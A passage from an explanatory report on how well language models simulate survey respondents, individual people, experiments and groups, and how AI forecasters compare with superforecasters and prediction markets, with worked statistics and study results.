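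The Yale researcher Claudio Novelli suggests a similar rule for political parties. He says in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that a party could use simulated focus groups to come up with ideas for an internal meeting, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. He also warns that language models simulate average behaviour well but outliers poorly, and outliers sometimes change other people's minds. A campaign that tests a slogan only on synthetic voters may therefore miss the people who would hate it enough to organise against it.

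Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University raises a different worry in the same discussion. If politicians learn what "the public" thinks from AI and repeat it in speeches, real people may come to believe it. A false synthetic poll could then become partly true, like the self-fulfilling forecasts that Merton described.

A more ambitious use combines synthetic respondents with a human sample, which Kennedy and colleagues suggest may work better than replacing people. Suppose a pollster interviews 500 randomly chosen people and 54 percent support a policy. She then has a model answer for the same 500 people, and 61 percent of its answers are in favour. When she runs the model on profiles of the whole population, the figure is 58 percent.

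The model is clearly too favourable to the policy, but she can still use the difference between its two figures. It suggests that her 500 people happened to be of slightly more supportive types than the population, by three points. If $\bar y$ is the human average, $\bar f_{\text{sample}}$ the model's average for the same people and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ its average for everyone, her estimate is

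$$\hat\theta=\bar y+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{all}}-\bar f_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\lambda$ sets how far to trust the model. With $\lambda=1$ the estimate is 51 percent, and with $\lambda=0.5$ it is 52.5. The model's constant lean cancels out because it affects both of its averages equally. Leakage does no harm here either, since the people's own answers anchor the result.

The gain depends on the correlation $r$ between the real and synthetic answers of the same individuals. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large number of profiles, $n$ interviews are worth about

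$$\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

ordinary ones. If $r$ is 0.8, the 500 interviews are worth about 1,390. If $r$ is 0.3, as it might be on an unfamiliar question, they are worth about 550. Ordinary weighting by age or party already captures some of this gain, so the language model's own contribution may be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the 500 people are a random sample. Like MRP, the method can't correct for an unrepresentative one.

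## Language models simulating individuals, experiments and groups

Most synthetic respondents stand for a type of person, so a pollster needs only their totals to be right. Some researchers also want language models to predict a particular person's answers, the result of an experiment or the behaviour of people who influence one another.

### Twins of real people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and views on current issues. The team then put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The people and their twins both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

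The twins gave the same answer as their human counterparts 68.85 percent of the time. But people don't always agree with themselves. When the participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only 81.25 percent of their answers. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{68.85}{81.25}\approx0.85$$

The study reported that the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. Dividing the twins' accuracy by the participants' own is reasonable, because nobody can predict an answer that changes at random. It also makes weak predictions look strong, because a score of zero means getting every answer wrong, and even guessing does better than that. A later version of the study, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, allows a comparison with always guessing the most common answer to each question.

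| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by people's own consistency | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the benchmark and people's own consistency each method closed. The interview closed half of it, a real achievement, but "50 percent" sounds much less like a copy of a person than "87 percent" does. In the twins' favour, a researcher could not always use this benchmark, because nobody knows the most common answer to a new question until somebody has asked it.

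A model can predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question at random, saying "yes" 80 percent of the time. Two of her answers will agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80 percent of the time, so its normalised accuracy (its accuracy divided by her consistency) will be 0.80/0.68 = 1.18.

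The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A small part of each interview was enough to provide much of the benefit. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

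The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money. Participants played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Twins based on interviews had the same error, and twins based on interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the twins' tendency to choose whatever earned the most.

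### Accuracy without individuality

The best-known public data for building twins come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,058 Americans answered about 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other subjects. Twins built from these answers were 71.7 percent accurate on held-back tasks, compared with 81.7 percent for the participants themselves when they repeated the tasks. The ratio of the two is 0.88, close to Park's, but random guessing would have scored 59.2 percent, a ratio of 0.72.

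Some of the errors occurred because the model's factual knowledge or reasoning was better than people's. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct answer, 54, so a misleading number shown beforehand did not sway them as it sways people. About 45 percent of people refused a vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10 percent risk, compared with only 4 percent of the twins.

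In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with the same participants. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a news article or accept a hiring decision made by an algorithm. The team specified the outcomes and main measures in advance.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---:|---:|
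| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| About 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what 14 demographic facts provided, but they improved the correlation. In an invented example of how this can happen, four people rate a product from 1 to 7, and two models predict their ratings.

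| Person | Real rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Both models are off by one point on average. Accuracy here is one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so both score 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. A firm choosing which customers to approach would want Model B, because it ranks the four people in the correct order, while Model A doesn't distinguish between them. A firm that only wants the average rating would do better with Model A, whose average is half a point too low, than with Model B, whose average is a full point too high.

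The twins were not accurate enough for either purpose. If the answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that ranking two randomly chosen people by their twins' answers is right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The twins' average answers were also off by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the typical sampling error in a survey of eight people.

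Park and colleagues had reported much higher correlations in their first version, but Peng and colleagues explain that the two teams measured different things. Park's team compared answers across questions for each person, which gives a model credit for predicting that almost everyone agrees with some statements and rejects others. Peng's team compared answers across people for each question, so the model has to predict how people differ.

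Even so, the newest interview-based twins seem more individual than Peng's. Peng and colleagues found that their twins answered more like the same language model given no personal information than like the real person. In the later version of Park's study, twins given interviews and surveys matched the real person 73 percent of the time and the generic model 64 percent.

A better language model may explain part of the difference, but newer models have not solved the problem on the Twin-2K-500 tasks. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six models and found accuracies from 67.8 to 72.0 percent, with most correlations across people below 0.30. The questions probably matter more, because a long conversation about someone's life reveals a lot about their attitudes to religion or work but little about how they will react to an unfamiliar hiring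 algorithm.

### Predicting the results of experiments

A researcher can also use a language model to predict a treatment effect. She has the model answer as a sample of people who have read one message, then as a sample who have read another, and subtracts one average answer from the other. Errors about individuals may cancel out in the averages, as they do in a poll.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 American survey experiments containing 476 treatment effects. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The version published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

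The correlation does not seem to depend on GPT-4 having been trained on the published results, because it was about as high for studies that were still unpublished and could not have been in the training data. This makes the result much stronger than most in the field. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of 53 studies, of which only this one compared a language model with human forecasters on new material.

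*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) notes that GPT-4's predictions had low correlations with the results of field experiments, which measure behaviour in everyday settings. GPT-4 was also poor at predicting how an effect would differ between groups, such as men and women. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had more success, reporting 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments from economics. Their method did worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

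Language models also tend to overestimate the size of effects, which a correlation can't reveal. Suppose every prediction is exactly $c$ times the real effect. The correlation is then a perfect 1, but compared with the naive benchmark of "no effect" the skill is

$$1-|c-1|$$

Predictions twice as large as the real effects are no more accurate than predicting no effect, and predictions three times as large have a skill of −1. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, twins based on interviews and surveys overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9, although their predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.92.

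Researchers can correct for this by dividing the predicted effect by the usual exaggeration, if it is stable. A researcher who doesn't may waste an experiment by recruiting too few people. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if she expects an effect 4.9 times too large, she will recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people she needs.

A simulation can also find effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Cui, Li and Zhou used language models to simulate 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where the original researchers had found none.

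Suppose a researcher tests 100 ideas for messages, of which 20 work, on a model with those two rates. Of these, 16 of the 20 good ideas and 66 of the 80 bad ones will pass. About 20 percent of the ideas that pass work, the same share as before the test. This is a worst case, because the two percentages may come from different models, and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect real effects. Ranking the ideas by predicted effect should be more useful than counting significant results, since Hewitt's predictions were quite informative about the relative size of effects.

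### Centaur and the psychology laboratory

Researchers can train a model on past experiments instead of prompting a general one. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved its predictions for studies outside its training data.

The most ambitious project of this type is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama on more than 10 million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur was better than established psychological models at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It also did well on some new experiments. Its builders wrote that it could "predict and simulate human behaviour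 in any experiment expressible in natural language".

Critics accepted many of the predictions but doubted that Centaur was a model of how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a short-term memory test, and it recalled as many as 256 digits, compared with about seven for people. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some experiments with misleading ones, such as always to choose a particular option. A system that understood the task should have followed the new instructions, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychological models did.

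Centaur could predict people's choices by using regularities in their earlier choices. In many of these experiments, a person chooses between the same options dozens of times, and Centaur receives the earlier choices before predicting the next one. If people repeat their last choice 80 percent of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat will be right 80 percent of the time, even with no information about the options. Centaur's developers partly addressed this objection by having it generate whole series of choices from its own earlier ones and checking that they resembled human series.

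Both sides can be right, because a program may predict choices well without producing them the way people do. The difference matters when a researcher changes the task, since the old regularities may then disappear. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins in new studies, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They caution that the older Llama model Centaur is built on, or the format of their questions, may explain the result.

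### Societies of language models

In the agent-based models of Schelling and Epstein, the modeller writes each agent's rules. A language model can generate the agents' behaviour instead, so they can hold conversations and react to situations that nobody programmed.

*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a well-known example, a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. Each agent worked roughly as follows:

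1. It recorded what it saw and heard in a memory written in ordinary language.
2. It retrieved the memories that seemed most relevant to the present situation.
3. From time to time it drew general conclusions from them, such as that a neighbour cared about research.
4. It planned its day, and changed the plan when something happened.

The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news spread through conversations, and five of the twelve agents she had invited turned up. To evaluate the agents, the team interviewed them and asked 100 people to judge how believable the answers were. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) also used interviews, before and after a simulation, to see how agents' beliefs had changed.

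These tests show that the agents are coherent, which was the aim for Smallville, but not that a real town would behave the same way. In a 2025 review, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argued that language models deepen the old validation problems of agent-based modelling. Modellers had long struggled to show that their rules matched real behaviour. With a language model, nobody can read the rules, the results may change with the wording of a prompt, and each run costs more, so researchers repeat the simulation less often. Many of the projects they reviewed relied on whether the behaviour looked plausible to validate their simulations, even though language models are very good at producing plausible text.

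Simulating individuals accurately would not be enough to predict what a group will do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example in 1978. In a crowd of 100, one person will riot alone, a second will join once one person is rioting, a third once two are, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If the second person instead waits for two rioters, nobody joins the first. A simulation could therefore be right about 99 of the 100 people and still predict a riot of 100 when only one person would actually riot.

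Agents that run on the same language model also share its errors. If they are all slightly too agreeable, the errors will not cancel out when the agents interact, and a simulated committee may settle a dispute that would divide a real one. To test such a simulation, researchers need records of how real groups behaved, such as how opinions spread through a network after an event. The event must be too recent to be in the model's training data.

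Larooij and Törnberg have themselves used language-model agents to test ways of reducing polarisation in a simulated social network. Like Schelling's model, such a simulation can suggest a mechanism worth investigating in real data.

### Reducing the number of human participants

A researcher who replaces people with simulated ones has no protection against bias, even when the simulation is usually accurate. Suppose a model overstates donations by two dollars for Democrats and understates them by two dollars for Republicans. With equal numbers of each, its overall average is right, but its estimate of how much more Democrats give than Republicans is four dollars too high. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled data with 90 percent accuracy. Treating these labels as real data distorted the final estimate by about 30 percent, and the stated margin of error contained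 the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

They recommend statistical calibration, which corrects the model with real people's answers. The method for combined samples in the previous section is one form of it.

In an experiment, calibration saves participants only if the model can tell apart people who received the same treatment. Much of the uncertainty in an experiment arises because one group may, by luck, contain more people who already liked the policy. A twin can help to correct for that luck only if it knows who those people are. Predicting the average effect correctly is no help here. If $r$ is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each treatment group, then replacing a share $s$ of the participants requires

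$$r^2>s$$

even with an unlimited supply of free predictions. To save 10 percent of the participants, the correlation must be above 0.32, and to save half of them it must be above 0.71.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) checked this for 12 experiments in the Twin-2K-500 data. The table shows four of them, with effects in standard deviations.

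| Experiment | Effect on people | Effect on twins | Correlation within groups | 1,000 people are worth at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Framing (gains or losses) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1,000 |
| Anchoring (a high or low number shown first) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 1,000 |
| Myside bias (favouring one's own country) | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 1,030 |
| Proportion dominance (judging by percentages) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 1,072 |

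The twins' estimate of the framing effect was close to the real one, but they could not have replaced any participants in that experiment. In the proportion dominance experiment, they predicted the wrong direction but would have reduced the number of participants needed by the most. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028, at which adding twins to a study of 1,000 people makes it worth about as much as a study of 1,001. No experiment reached a correlation of 0.32, so the twins could not have made up for a 10 percent shortage of participants in any of them.

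Many of these experiments concern habits of reasoning that a personal profile may not reveal. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a more favourable subject, the beliefs Democrats and Republicans hold about each other. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, had an average correlation of 0.22 within groups. The largest gain in any version was equivalent to increasing a sample of 1,000 people to about 1,074.

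The best results so far are modestly useful. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined estimate was as precise as one from up to 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. For an expensive medical survey, needing a tenth fewer human responses could be worthwhile. In a small study, measuring the model's errors takes so many people that the researcher might as well use their answers alone.

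Calibration is better at removing bias than at reducing the number of interviews needed. On the questions about the two parties, GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were about 47 points away from the human results. Wang and colleagues reduced the gap to 3.5 points by correcting the estimates with the answers of 500 people. But most of that accuracy came from those answers, and in many of the tests, adding the model's predictions made the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone.

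van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, also treat predictions as an addition to human data. They provide software that helps researchers divide a budget between interviews and simulated answers. If the correlation is close to zero, all the money should go to interviews, however cheap the simulations are.

Calibration can also help when nobody has answered the question yet. In *SYN-DIGITS*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) had digital twins of 500 people rate 250 films. They used the twins' answers to learn how ratings of one film relate to ratings of the others, then applied that relationship to the real people's ratings. For example, if twins who like two thrillers also tend to like a third, the method predicts that real people who like the first two will like the third, whatever their own twins said.

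This raised the correlation with real ratings from 0.35 to 0.52. Putting the same real ratings into the language model's prompt raised it only to 0.41. The method assumes that tastes are related in the same way among twins as among people, which is reasonable for films. There are no human answers to the new question to check that assumption against, so the method can't guarantee an unbiased result.

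### Twins for sale

Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a Stanford spin-off based on Park's research, raised $100 million to simulate human decisions. Park's study is good evidence that long interviews help a language model predict people's attitudes, but poor evidence that it can predict what they will do with their money, since the twins predicted choices in the economic games no better than the average choice did. A retailer using such a model to decide on a new product would be relying on it to predict spending, which it does less well than predicting attitudes.

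Simile may have better data or methods than the published studies. It could show this by forecasting results for many new products in advance and comparing its forecasts with three cheap alternatives: the average result for earlier products, simulated customers based only on demographic facts, and a small survey of real people.

Some of the researchers who tested the Twin-2K-500 twins also run a free platform for simulated surveys, described in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Venkat and colleagues call the twins' record mixed and advise users to test the twins before relying on them. They also report that 99.6 percent of 197,000 simulated answers were valid on the first attempt. An answer counted as valid if it was in the right format, such as a whole number from 1 to 7, whether or not the real person would have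 chosen it.

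## Forecasting events with human judgement and language models

Digital twins and synthetic respondents imitate individual people. A forecaster can also skip the simulation and ask a well-informed person or a language model how likely an event is, such as a government falling this year or a central bank cutting interest rates.

### Experts and superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed about how it was going and what would happen next. As Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), this made him wonder what "expert" meant. Over about twenty years he collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up,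 slow down or stay about the same. The experts were hardly more accurate, if at all, than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance, and they were less accurate than simple statistical rules.

Some people did much better in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015 on hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2 percent each year "superforecasters". About 70 percent of superforecasters stayed in the top group the following year, whereas nearly all would have dropped out if their scores had been due to luck. They usually started from a base rate, changed their estimates often and in small steps, and argued with one another in teams.

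Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, had 86 teams of social scientists forecast a year of monthly figures for American life satisfaction, party support, polarisation and prejudice, starting in May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams made new or revised forecasts. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than a historical average, a "no change" rule, a straight-line trend or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The pandemic made the year unusual, but the simple rules were tested on the same year. Teams did better if they knew the subject, combined several disciplines, relied on past data and kept their models simple.

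### How a language-model forecaster works

A language model can give a probability straight away, but the best systems put it through a longer routine. The Forecasting Research Institute, which tests human and AI forecasters, describes the system built by the company Cassi in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems of this kind work roughly as follows:

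1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each.
2. The program gathers news and data, and throws out whatever is old or irrelevant.
3. Several models, or several runs of one model, each estimate the probability.
4. Another model compares their reasoning and settles on one figure.
5. In some systems, a formula corrects that figure for errors the system has made in the past.

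Suppose three runs give 60, 70 and 80 percent, which average 70. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found that language models hedge, so a developer may want to push their probabilities away from 50 percent. One formula for doing so is

$$p'=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

where the developer estimates $a$ from earlier questions. With $a=1.5$, 70 percent becomes 78. This improves the Brier score only if events that the system rates at 70 percent actually happen more than about 74 percent of the time, the midpoint of the two figures.

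On questions with known answers, this system scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, points out that this was a hindcast and that a few of the search results leaked later information. The system's live test covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether its forecasts were more or less accurate than the market's.

### Catching up with the best humans

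The Forecasting Research Institute's main test, ForecastBench, avoids leakage by asking only about events that have not happened yet. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *ForecastBench*, superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. In a later comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. By July 2026, the institute no longer found a statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and the best systems, which came from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind.

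The humans in this comparison answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, when collaborating and updating are two of the habits that make them accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench shows that AI has caught up with superforecasters working in poor conditions. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

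The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems ("bots") with ten professional forecasters on the same questions in the same season. The table, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), shows the score of a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the team did as well as the professionals.

| Season | Bots' score |
|---|---:|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
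| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, so these results apply to the best systems, not to every system a customer might buy.

### With and without market prices

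Prediction markets are a demanding benchmark. A study of about a million questions and contracts found that the probabilities given by crowds and markets mostly matched how often events happened, though with bias in some important areas (EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters are shown the platform's price as it stood ten days before their answers are due. A forecaster can therefore do well by copying that price. Good Judgment pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

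Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much forecasters improved on the market price. On the 57 settled market questions from 2024, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, a skill of 0.17. The next table converts ForecastBench's published index back into difficulty-adjusted Brier scores. The institute ran the baseline models itself, without the tools that outside teams add.

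| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---:|
| Always 50 percent | 0.250 |
| Baseline models, price hidden | 0.235 |
| Baseline models, price shown | 0.102 |
| The price shown, copied exactly | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 0.060 |
| Cassi's system | 0.055 |

The baseline models barely improved on a forecast of "50 percent" when they weren't given the price, and when they were, they would have scored better by copying it. Of 527 entries, many of them old or basic models, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was reliably better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system came closest. Copying the price can't explain its score, because even the latest price on the day the forecasts were due would have scored only 0.077.

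The other half of ForecastBench's questions cover topics such as economic data and counts of conflict events, and have no market price. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these questions in May 2026, before they did so on market questions. This is good evidence that the systems can forecast without using a market price, though the skill is mostly in finding records and working out base rates, which a program can do faster than any person.

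A model that is less accurate than the market can still improve a forecast. In this invented example, a forecaster takes the market's probabilities for two events and moves each a third of the way towards the model's.

| | Event that happened | Event that did not | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Market | 60% | 60% | 0.260 |
| Model | 96% | 75% | 0.282 |
| Combination | 72% | 65% | 0.250 |

The model is too confident, but it raises its estimate more for the event that happened. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) found the same pattern in 4,974 questions. The best model's error was 25 percent larger than that of existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, but combining model forecasts with the existing ones reduced the latter's error by 3.4 percent. The models helped more where few people had traded or forecast. Showing them the existing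 forecast first halved the benefit.

Some developers say they have beaten the market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Stories like this are weak evidence, because founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it.

### Politics and other subjects

Few tests score political questions separately, and a low Brier score on politics may only mean that the questions were easy. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), the best single models scored between 0.075 and 0.111 on politics and between 0.210 and 0.247 on finance. Many political questions are about whether something dramatic will happen soon. It usually doesn't, so a constant low forecast scores well. A finance question such as whether a share price will rise this week is harder to forecast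 because the odds are closer to even.

Li, Li and Cong (2026, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*) gave models questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without access to search or market prices. Across all subjects, four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the base rate, a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. On politics, with at most 64 questions, they scored between 0.165 and 0.219. On geopolitics, with at most 34 questions, one version scored 0.102 and a newer one 0.229. These samples are too small to show whether models are worse at politics than at other subjects, and stronger models have since replaced all four.

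In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). At the time, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in an unfinished Metaculus tournament. For one question, a system had read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that built that system. He compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict tests.

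Good human forecasters can still beat a market on politics. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket across 16 races. The superforecasters led whichever way the undecided race in Alaska went. But Good Judgment was scoring its own forecasters, and they had been more confident than the market about Democrats in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. Democrats did unexpectedly well almost everywhere that year, so most of the lead may come from that one shared surprise.

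Outside politics, the best models can also match the market without beating it. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the best of seven models scored 0.497 over 104 football matches and the bookmakers scored 0.498. Lower scores are better, and giving a win, a draw and a loss equal chances scores 0.667. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on past US interest-rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

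### What would happen if

Governments usually want conditional forecasts. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) tested language models on these using simulated worlds that they could replay a thousand times from the same point. In a strategy game with five rival civilisations, they told 24 models one true fact about the future and asked them to revise a forecast. Where the fact mattered, the models nearly always revised their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. None of them beat a base rate that ignored the fact.

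In a simulated epidemic, all 23 models that completed the test forecast infections under a vaccination campaign better than a benchmark that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, only seven of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations. Lee and colleagues ran most models at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results probably understate what the models can do. The results also fit an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems in that test did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

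### Forecasts about AI

Forecasters have been poor at predicting the progress of AI itself. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table shows some of these comparisons. FrontierMath tests mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
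|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
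| AI solves a major open mathematical problem | AI researchers, in 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize problems that year. AI did solve one, so their Brier score on that question was 0.90.

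Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low because progress had sped up in 2024 and he placed his estimates halfway between the old trend and the new one. Superforecasters may have had a similar problem. Staying close to the base rate works well when most things stay the same, but it leads to large errors when a quantity keeps doubling.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace it described, an estimate they later revised to 75 percent. Todd's forecast of revenue also looked too high. Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities more than the speed of social change, and most were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment.

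The misses are also less independent than their number suggests. Faster progress than expected raised test scores, revenue and the number of solved problems together, much as one polling error can make forecasts wrong in several states. Earlier forecasters made the opposite mistake of expecting progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. No computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997.

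### Old failures and new systems

Past failures are a good guide to a new system only if their causes are still present, so even an accurate test of last year's model can be a poor guide to this year's. In the second quarter of 2025, the Metaculus scores suggested that bots were falling further behind human forecasters, but a year later the two were level.

Some of the old obstacles came from the forecasters. Experts held on to favourite theories, nobody scored their predictions, and Simulmatics could not talk to Vietnamese villagers in their own language. AI systems can remove many of these obstacles, because they read quickly in many languages and developers can score them on thousands of questions. Other obstacles come from the events themselves. A better model would still have few past presidential elections to learn from, and could not predict in August an accident that happens in September.

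Success in one field does not guarantee success in another. A mathematical program can check a proof immediately and try again if it fails, while an election forecaster gets one result, months later. Newer OpenAI models were much better at mathematics than older ones, but Verasight found no reliable improvement in how well they predicted survey answers.

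## From predicting people to persuading them

Campaigns pay for predictions of how people will behave because, unlike forecasters, they want to change the outcome. Targeted persuasion involves three steps, each of which can fail separately: inferring a person's traits, choosing a message to suit those traits, and changing what the person believes or does. Companies that sell it tend to treat these steps as one.

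### How the gain from targeting shrinks

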